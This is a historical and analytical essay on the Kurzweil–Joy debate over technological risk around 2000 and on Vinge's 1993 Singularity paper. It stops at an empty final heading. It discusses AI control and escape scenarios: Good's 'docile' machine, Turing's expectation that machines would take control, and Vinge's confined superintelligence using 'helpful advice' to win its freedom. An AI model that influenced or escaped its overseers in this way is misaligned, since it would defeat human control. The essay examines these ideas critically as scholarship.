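# Ray Kurzweil, Bill Joy and the dispute over the technological future around 2000

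## Who disagreed with whom, and when?

Around 2000, the American technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy argued publicly about where computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) would take the human species. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence in the coming century and that people would merge with them and come close to immortality. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, found much of this believable, and it frightened him. In an April 2000 essay in the magazine *Wired*, he argued that the same technologies might end the human species and that researchers should give up the most dangerous of them. Kurzweil replied in October. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive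 within a generation, and had written about it with both hope and dread.

### The three authors

Kurzweil was an inventor before he became a forecaster. Jacob Weisberg, introducing him in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), credited him with the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and the first text-to-speech synthesizer. His technical field is pattern recognition, the branch of computing that teaches machines to identify letters, sounds or faces. He published his first book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990.

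Joy had built a good part of the software and hardware that the internet of the 1990s ran on. Dixon (2000), in the newspaper profile *Manifest Technology*, reports that he earned an engineering degree from the University of Michigan in 1975 and then went to graduate school at Berkeley, where he led the design of the university's version of the Unix operating system. Berkeley gave the code away for others to study and improve, and it became the standard in teaching and research. So many people wanted it that Joy never finished his doctorate. He left in 1982 to help found Sun, where he worked on microprocessors and the Java programming language and became chief scientist in 1998. None of this was work on artificial intelligence, and Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, says he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine when he designed software and chips.

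Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Kurzweil's website later reprinted Vinge's 1993 paper as *What is the Singularity?*, with a biographical note that lists *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky* among his Hugo Award winners. The paper anticipated the dispute, but Vinge took no side in it. Joy's essay discusses Kurzweil and other writers on robots and nanotechnology at length but doesn't mention Vinge or use his term "Singularity".

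### The terms they used

Vinge uses the word "Singularity" for the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human, and beyond which forecasts based on human experience fail. Kurzweil uses it for the same transition, which he attributes to the exponential progress of technology.

Most of these forecasts relied on Moore's law, the observation, credited to Gordon Moore of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, puts the interval at about 24 months. He adds that smaller transistors also run faster, because the electrons have less distance to travel, so computing power grows roughly fourfold every two years. Writers of the time often used the name for growth in computing power generally, as Joy did when he wrote that by 2030 machines would probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers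 of 2000. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), or one every eighteen months over thirty years. Joy, though alarmed, was therefore projecting slower growth than Kurzweil, who claimed that computing power was then doubling every eleven or twelve months.

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR, counting artificial intelligence as part of robotics. He thought self-replication set them apart from earlier technologies. An organism, machine or program that can copy itself produces copies that can do the same. Their number again grows by doubling, but the doublings can come much faster. A machine that copied itself once a day, and whose copies did the same, would have more than a million descendants in three weeks if nothing stopped them and the raw material didn't run out.

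Bacteria and computer viruses already replicate, but the replicator in nanotechnology, the assembler, was only a proposal. It would be a molecular machine that built products by placing molecules precisely, so in principle it could build another assembler. The idea came from Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* impressed Joy in the mid-1980s. Nobody had built an assembler by 2000, and chemists and physicists disagreed about whether it was possible.

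### From a NASA symposium to a hotel bar

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* records that he first put the Singularity into print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He presented the full argument ten years later at VISION-21, a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute on 30 and 31 March 1993. The NASA proceedings list him among the featured speakers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been promising something similar for thirty years, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version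 of the paper that winter.

Joy met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998, at Telecosm, a technology conference that the writer George Gilder ran. The philosopher William Dembski moderated a discussion there of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, and Dembski (2021), in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, places the event at Lake Tahoe. (He dates it partly by baseball, since Sammy Sosa and Mark McGwire were then chasing each other for the home-run lead.)

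Joy's account, published about a year and a half later, is the main source for what the men said to each other. He and Kurzweil had both finished their sessions, and Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Kurzweil came over, and he and Searle resumed their argument from an earlier panel, which Joy had missed. Kurzweil held that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people were going to become robots, or fuse with robots, "or something like that", as Joy puts it. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious.

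Joy had heard such talk before and had considered it science fiction. Now Kurzweil, whose inventions he respected, was giving him a strong argument that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. In the bar, Kurzweil gave him an advance copy of part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Reading it made Joy more uneasy, and he felt sure that Kurzweil had to be understating both the dangers and the probability of a bad outcome.

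Kurzweil's recollections broadly agree with this but differ in emphasis. In his November 2000 talk, he mentioned the bar in Lake Tahoe and Searle's presence, and said that colleagues in nanotechnology had been chiding him for the conversation that set Joy on his course. He had expected his exchanges with Searle to cause more controversy, but fewer people turned out to care about consciousness. On a later panel, printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said critics had faulted his first book for paying too little attention to the dangers of technology, so he put them into the second, where Joy "picked up on the downside scenarios."

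Each man claimed the dangers as his own subject. Joy thought the book played them down, while Kurzweil thought Joy had found them there. Both can be right. Kurzweil's chronology is less reliable, since he says Joy's article came out "about eight months later", and if he was counting from the conversation, it was about eighteen months. Joy's version is also open to doubt because he wrote it after he had become convinced, which gave him some reason to remember one conversation as the start of his alarm.

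### Two books, an essay and a reply

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* both came out in 1999. Moravec, a founder of the large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to succeed human beings altogether. The Foresight Institute's *controversial spiritual robots debate now online* reproduces a panel announcement that describes the two books as independent works with much the same message, that computers would surpass people within the coming century. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter assembled the panel, which included Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec, to ask whether any of this was plausible.

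Some early critics attacked the premise, as Searle had done in the bar. Dembski questioned whether people are "spiritual machines" in the title of his response to Kurzweil, published in the journal *First Things* in October 1999. Joy instead looked for reasons to doubt the timetable. He read Moravec at about the same time as Kurzweil and showed passages from both to his friends. One of his reasons for doubt was that he had come to think nanotechnology might never work, but he changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from individual molecules was now practical.

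"Why the future doesn't need us" appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In it Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Dixon reports that after the essay Joy was publishing follow-up articles and giving public talks at a rate of at least one a week, including a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton scheduled for 11 October.

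Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril*, published in the trade paper *Interactive Week* on 23 October. He granted that the dangers were real and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, but he objected to Joy's remedy. He thought it neither possible nor right to abandon a field as broad as nanotechnology, and wanted researchers to renounce only narrowly defined dangerous designs. A few weeks later, before an audience interested in nanotechnology, he was harsher, calling Joy's prescription "basically totalitarian".

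### An insider in a boom

Warnings about technology were common in 2000, and Kurzweil remarked that Joy's were not entirely new. He thought they drew attention because of who Joy was. He compared him to George Soros, the currency speculator, whose rather vague criticisms of unrestrained capitalism had made news because he was a capitalist. Joy had similar standing in technology. *Fortune* had called him "The Edison of the Internet". That July, Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, introduced him to readers as the co-founder of Sun and a former co-chair of the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. Joy had also started a venture-capital firm with two colleagues from Sun in 1999.

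The essay came at the height of the internet boom, which is part of its argument. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories. Joy wrote that companies controlled almost all of the GNR technologies, in an "age of triumphant commercialism" that was producing the most lucrative inventions ever seen. Competition pushed the work forward, he argued, and "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". This was an uncomfortable argument for a senior figure at Sun, which had much to gain from faster computers. Joy took care to say that he was no Luddite and had always believed in the material progress that good engineering brings.

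But Joy's authority had limits that matter for judging the essay. He knew microprocessors and networks at first hand, but on genetic engineering and molecular machines he depended on books and on what friends in those fields told him, and he said openly that he was entering the argument as a generalist. People listened to him about assemblers and engineered plagues because he was an insider in the computer industry, though he was not an expert on either subject.

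### Similar forecasts, opposite advice

Kurzweil and Joy differed more in mood than in forecast, though organisers liked to pair them as optimist and pessimist. In *The Human Machine Merger*, Kurzweil says that he and Joy "share a vision of what will be feasible in future times". He often sided with Joy when other people joined them on a panel. At Harvard in the autumn of 2000, a Nobel laureate dismissed worries about self-replicating nanotechnology, saying it was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so it would take only 20 or 25 years.

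Joy's dates were close to Kurzweil's. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, while Kurzweil thought nanotechnological replicators were at least one decade away and probably more than two. Joy expected enough computing power for an intelligent robot by 2030, and Kurzweil expected computers to reach the raw capacity of a human brain around 2020. They agreed that the nearest danger was a college laboratory able to make a self-replicating pathogen. Kurzweil's optimism was also qualified, and Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

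Joy concluded from this common ground that scientists should stop work on anything too dangerous to have. Kurzweil thought they should continue, with safeguards, because stopping would lead to more deaths and leave the field to the least responsible people in it. Their dates differed by about a decade at most, which seems too little to explain why their recommendations differed so much.

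## How did Vinge describe both survival and ruin in 1993?

Vinge gave his 1993 paper the subtitle "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". He thought people could not avoid creating minds greater than their own, and he was unsure whether they could steer events so as to survive. By the end of the paper, he doubted that the best and worst outcomes were as different as they look.

### From science fiction to a forecast

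Vinge took the word "singularity" from physics, where it refers to the centre of a black hole, at which the known laws break down and prediction fails. The Long Now Foundation credits him with applying that metaphor to human events. He did so in the *Omni* piece, and *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces the page as the term's first use in its present technological sense. In stories Vinge wrote from 1984 to 1986, civilisation and everyone else disappear while a few characters are sealed off from time.

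By 1993 Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had been the first to meet the problem. Those who tried to work out realistically what technology would do had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but their careful extrapolations now placed it in the near future. He also saw a predecessor in the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge believed von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself thought a singularity required greater-than-human intelligence. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

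### Four routes, mostly on one road

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that one could fairly call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He took this variety as a reason for confidence. But as he noted, every route except biology depends largely on better computer hardware, so those three could stall together.

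Vinge reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where participants generally agreed that a machine could have a mind but disagreed about the brain's computing power. A minority thought the brain was no more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest computers of the day. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A few others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times as powerful as those computers.

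If hardware kept doubling every eighteen months, even that enormous gap would close. The optimists' factor of a thousand is ten doublings, or fifteen years, so computers would draw level around 2007, counting from 1992. The pessimists' factor of ten billion is about thirty-three doublings, or fifty years, which puts the date around 2042. But Vinge thought the doubling might not last. If the pessimists were right, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. People would then have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up. He thought they would probably regard the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

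Vinge thought self-aware machines would come only after computers had grown substantially more powerful than the brain, because they would also need software, and writing it would probably involve many false starts.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge took his paper's central idea, runaway machine improvement, from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought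 it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The proviso is close to circular, because people would be relying on the machine for instructions on controlling it, and they could trust those instructions only if they already had some control over it. Yet Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry back to 1951, when Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Good was already writing in 1959 about the need to give such machines goals friendly to humans.

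Vinge thought Good had understood how machine intelligence could run away but had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. A machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge also argued from evolution that the change would be fast. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test solutions in their heads rather than on living creatures. Machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and people. The change might surprise even the researchers who set it off, who would think they were only "tweaking some parameters".

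### Bans, locks and rules

Vinge argued in one paragraph that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. His one example of a ban came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he gave no historical case of governments trying and failing to suppress a technology.

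Drexler, who also expected superhuman machines soon, had proposed confining them with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge answered by comparing such a machine to a person shut in a house, with only limited data passing in and out, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of thinking, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thought take a little over five minutes of the masters' time.

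The example shows how much time a fast mind would have, but escape also takes information. The prisoner would learn about the outside world only as quickly as the masters' data arrived, and might spend most of those years with nothing new to think about. The part about advice is harder to answer. People would build such a machine for its answers, and every answer they acted on would be a way for it to affect the world. They could prevent this only by not acting on its answers, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

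Another option was to build rules into the mind, like the laws governing robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous ones. He still found the idea attractive, because a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He added that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being. But he didn't show that the loss of ability would be large, only asserted it. If the loss were small, or if customers preferred a machine they could trust, competition would favour the safe design.

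### Faster minds and greater minds

The prisoner in the house is a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at a million times human speed, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought. Strong superhumanity would require a mind that was better as well as faster. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living a thousand years as a dog. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

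Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak kind. He thought people would make better guesses about the world after the Singularity by considering the strong kind. He admitted it was hard to say precisely what strong superintelligence would be like, which leaves the paper's most important concept the least defined.

Vinge wrote that that world could be "pretty bad". The human race might die out, but he thought the way people treat animals suggested a possibility that might be more frightening. Minds of roughly human ability would still have work, in the control systems of machines or in the lower functions of much larger minds. Some might only process signals, and would resemble whales more than people. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. None of them need be flesh and blood,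 yet they might be the closest thing left to humanity.

Vinge could offer only a moral hope against this, which he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe it because it's hard to say what the stronger party would gain. He couldn't find where Good had written it, and asked readers for help in his notes.

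### Amplifying people

Vinge hoped for a gentler route through what he called intelligence amplification, reaching superhuman ability by joining people with computers and networks instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought this was already happening, mostly unrecognised. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He also thought amplification would be much easier than artificial intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind and engineers could start from there.

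Vinge's practical proposals included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, portable interfaces, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He thought the internet was developing fastest of these and might bring on the Singularity first. Direct links to the brain were more speculative. A connection carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million, but surgeons would need to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Since the adult brain might have no use for an extra high-bandwidth channel, he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the connection in place.

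Vinge had expected this survey to yield some clearly safer approaches, but admitted that it hadn't. Some of the proposals looked frightening. An early reader pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Millions of years of evolution have also made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human. Vinge claimed only that amplification deserved consideration and might offer more options.

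### The best case

Vinge then supposed that people could get everything they hoped for. They would become their own successors, and remembering their origins would temper any remaining injustice. Those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, and perhaps would even appear to command godlike slaves. Progress would continue, and people could live for as long as they could make the universe last.

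This picture began to trouble Vinge when he considered immortality. He argued that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it used to be. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), he compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. It still colours a bathtub, and some blue is visible in a swimming pool, but in the end it's like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic. When Kelly said that this sounded like birth, Vinge agreed but added that it would still be "the end of Kevin Kelly".

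Networks would raise the same difficulty more directly. Strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem.

Vinge wrote that this vision fits our happiest dreams from one angle and is a lot like his worst case from another. He didn't explain the likeness, but in both cases minds become parts of something larger. In the worst case, human-like minds survive as components used for narrow tasks. In the best case, people merge into larger minds and separate again as the work requires. People in the best case could be said to choose it, though a choice matters most to a self that lasts long enough to live with it, and Vinge expected such selves to disappear.

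Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which he thought depended on isolated, unchanging minds with thin connections between them. He didn't expect ethics to vanish; Good's rule might survive, and there might be rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. But good and evil become hard to apply only to beings who have already merged and grown. Everyone who would live through the transition starts out as an isolated mind of the old kind, and killing or enslaving such people would be wrong in the ordinary way.

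### Hanson says "Uncle"

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity, and thirteen did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and the discussion continued for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, where enthusiasts talked about how technology might overcome human limits.

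In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned how fast the expected change would be. He wrote that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become much faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference, and that they would be most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then growth might mean a doubling every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

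Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of building superhuman AI, had calculated how a faster runaway could happen. If computers do the research themselves and take two years to double their own speed, they will then be twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, their speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the doubling time of hardware had not, as far as he knew, shortened in proportion to the number of people working on it, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was implausible as it stood. He said that he had meant it to illustrate feedback, and that it left out improvements in intelligence as opposed to speed.

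Vinge reduced his claim to two statements: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the advances it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis to defend, and now it seemed to come down to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". His complaint was fair, because the 1993 paper got much of its force from predicting an extremely rapid change, and Vinge wouldn't defend that prediction at length on the list. But a slow Singularity could still end human predominance, so Hanson's objections to the speed don't rule out the main danger.

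The milder wording did help Vinge in one way, because it allowed for reasons to prefer one route to the Singularity over another. He had told Kelly that things would be "completely unknowable" afterward, and if that were literally true, nobody could have such reasons. Finney argued on the list that even insects can predict people in the few respects that matter to the insects. Butterflies avoid humans, and lice and cockroaches thrive among them. People might likewise understand enough about superhuman minds to prepare for them, without following their thoughts.

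### Inevitability and the avalanche

Vinge thought some preparation was possible. He wrote that people are the initiators and that even the largest avalanche starts from something small, so people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make some outcomes less hostile than others. He added that, as with an avalanche, the right nudge may not be clear.

Vinge's case that the Singularity is inevitable rests on competition, which proves less than he claimed. Competition gives a country or company a strong reason not to stop alone, but they might all agree to stop if they could check on one another, which is roughly the possibility Joy later pursued. Vinge's own account gives them a motive, since whoever first builds a superhuman machine gains very little if nobody can confine it or use it as a tool. The best defence of his view is that every step brings an advantage and researchers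 can't tell which one will start the runaway, so rivals who would all refuse the last step might still take it by accident. That makes the Singularity likely, though not inevitable, if rivals can't agree on where to stop.

Vinge did not treat the Singularity as certain, either. When he ranked the possibilities on the list in September 1998, as preserved by Finney and colleagues, he put a very sudden transition first, arising from computing spread finely across many small devices. He ranked no Singularity at all second, reasoning that people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software and so would be saved by incompetence rather than by law.

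Setting the initial conditions, then, mostly means choosing how the Singularity arrives. But the competition that defeats bans and safety rules would also work against a slower or kinder route, and Vinge didn't explain how a nudge could overcome it. Intelligence amplification comes closest to an answer because it is profitable. Vinge noted that companies were already putting a lot of effort into portable computing for ordinary economic reasons, so competition would push developers along that path anyway. However, he had hoped to find that this path was safer, and he did not.

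## What did Kurzweil forecast, and why did he expect it to go well?

Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil claimed to have found a law that governed the pace of technological progress. He expected that progress to free people from disease and poverty, and eventually from death.

### A law of feedback

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) restated and extended an argument from his 1999 book. He claimed that every evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. Engineers, for example, design new computers on the computers they already have. He also described a second kind of feedback, in which people spend more on computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He called this double exponential growth.

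Kurzweil applied the law to living things as well as machines. By his estimate, the first cells took billions of years to develop, the major changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Human technology then continued the acceleration at a pace that DNA couldn't match.

His mathematical model of computing starts with two quantities: W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, which means ordinary exponential growth. Next he let N, the spending on computers, grow exponentially too. Now dW/dt = kNW, so the logarithm of W grows exponentially, and W itself is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is wrong. It simplifies to a constant raised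 to the power of t², which grows more slowly. But his assumptions do lead to the result he wanted.)

The model's weak point is its assumption that k is constant, which means that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, k falls and growth may slow down. Only evidence can show whether the feedback stays strong, since the model just describes what would happen if it did.

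### Five kinds of computer

Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The points curved upward on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2000. This doesn't answer Hanson's objection that extra researchers had not sped up the doublings in proportion, because the doubling rate only roughly tripled while the computer industry grew far more.

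Moore's law applies only to integrated circuits. Kurzweil called them the fifth technology to sustain the growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and he thought three-dimensional circuits would come next.

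The chart is the strongest part of Kurzweil's case because it measures something definite over a long period. But it includes only four changes from one technology to another, and the feedback argument doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready when the old technology stops improving. Kurzweil knew the usual objection that exponential growth ends, as it did when rabbits in Australia ran short of food and space. He replied that technology draws on its own accumulated tools and on human ingenuity, which he considered relatively unbounded. But ingenious people still have to find a device that physics allows and that a factory can make cheaply.

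Kurzweil mentioned another explanation for Moore's law. Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, regarded it as a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac was right, growth was regular partly because companies planned it that way, and they could stop when it was no longer profitable.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil thought most forecasters went wrong by taking the "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that the present pace of change will continue. That assumption works for a few years because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. He preferred the "historical exponential" view, which assumes that the pace will keep increasing. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and the effect was obvious, although the growth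 rate was identical.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The total depends on which rate is applied to each decade. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years, while counting each at its opening rate gives 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 10,230 years. A rate that rises smoothly gives a total between the two.

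| How each decade counts | Progress from 2000 to 2100, in years at the rate of 2000 | Calendar years needed for the first 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| At its opening rate | 10,230 | 34 |
| At a smoothly rising rate | about 14,760 | 30 |
| At its closing rate | 20,460 | 25 |

Kurzweil's other figures fit a calculation that applies the rate of progress reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. He told the Nobel laureate at Harvard that a century of progress would take 25 years. The Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity* summarises a later talk in which he expected 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. His method gives a total nearly 40 per cent higher than if the rate rose continuously, but 15,000 years of progress in a century would be just as startling.

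Progress in general is harder to measure than computing speed per dollar because it has no units. Kurzweil relied on the intervals between "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, and said that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth. Someone who ranked railways, anaesthetics and the telegraph above the aeroplane could disagree, and no measurement would settle the matter. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the online version of one of his talks, he counted the entire twentieth century as only 25 years of change at the then-current rate.

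By Kurzweil's own figures, hardware and progress seem only loosely connected. If computing power doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in a decade, while he estimates that the rate of progress only doubles in that time. Half of the 20,460 years of progress would come in the 2090s, so the total depends largely on his forecast for the end of the century.

Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that people use these machines, and "that's where exponential change stops". In his exchange with Kurzweil, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he asked whether word processors running on millions of transistors had helped anyone write better than Socrates or Descartes. (Socrates left no writings, but this doesn't affect the argument.) He argued that human needs for food, shelter and affection had hardly changed in thousands of years, so a technology helps only when it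 matches people's ability to use it.

Kurzweil accepted that unaided people couldn't keep up with accelerating technology, but he expected them to join their brains to machines. So the later and larger part of the 20,000 years of progress he forecast depends on this merger, which in turn depends on engineers understanding the brain.

### The brain as a computer

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying three numbers. He took 100 billion neurons, with an average of 1,000 connections each, and allowed 200 calculations per second in every connection:

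10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He called this estimate conservatively high. In his model, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, a little later than the 2019 or 2020 he gave in his book. Around 2049, it would buy the computing power of all human brains, which he took to number ten billion.

The 2023 date depends heavily on how quickly computing power per dollar doubles. The curve Kurzweil fitted to his data puts $1,000 of computing in 2000 at about 2.5 billion calculations per second, roughly an eight-millionth of the brain's power. Closing that gap takes about 23 doublings, so $1,000 of computing matches the brain in 2023 if power doubles every year, but in 2046 if it doubles every two years. From 2000, where the forecast begins, Kurzweil also switched to counting the simpler operations of a neural network (a program loosely modelled on connected neurons),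 which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. This change brought the date forward by about six years.

The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny structures inside neurons perform quantum computation, which would make the brain far more powerful than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil doubted it, but he also calculated how much such an error would delay his forecast. If neurons were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, the delay would be about nine years, and if they were a billion times more complex, about 24. These delays are short only because he expected computing power to double at ever shorter intervals. At a constant rate of one doubling every two years, a billionfold increase would take 60 years. His confidence that misjudging the brain would not delay his forecast by much therefore depended on that acceleration.

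### Does faster hardware supply the software?

Dertouzos had written in a magazine column that chips could get faster without getting smarter. Kurzweil agreed that computing power was necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. It also required what he called the software of intelligence, and he thought the best way to get that was to copy it from the brain.

Kurzweil described several ways to learn the brain's design. Researchers could freeze a brain, slice it thinly and record every connection. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon was planning to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Kurzweil expected that by about 2030 billions of nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells, would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it from inside. Engineers would then work out what each region does and write an efficient program that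 does the same. Lloyd Watts had already done this for a good part of human hearing, with software that located and identified sounds as they arrived.

Kurzweil supported the plan with an argument from genetics. The human genome holds only about a billion bytes. After removing repetition, he estimated the brain's initial design at about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. Experience then makes the brain more than ten million times as complex. But a short description can still be very hard to find. The genome also operates inside a living cell, over years of growth, and a list of its contents doesn't explain how a finished brain thinks.

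Kurzweil could chart the exponential improvement in scanners, but he had no similar chart for understanding what the scans meant. His nearest evidence was speech-recognition software, a business he had been in. Between 1985 and 2000 the price fell from $5,000 to $50 while the vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000, so the price per word fell by a factor of 10,000, halving about every thirteen or fourteen months. However, he gave accuracy, the measure in his comparison closest to intelligence, only as poor, fair and good. One product also can't show that software as a whole keeps pace with hardware.

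Kurzweil considered scanning and copying the brain the more compelling route to machine intelligence, but he also expected engineers to train large neural networks to understand language. Computers could then read on their own by the second decade of the twenty-first century and go on to work through the world's literature.

He expected a machine that reached human level by either route to pass it at once, because electronic circuits were already more than ten million times faster than the brain's and machines can share what they learn. His company had spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and any other computer could then download the result in seconds. A person who learns French cannot pass it on that quickly.

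### Merging with the machines

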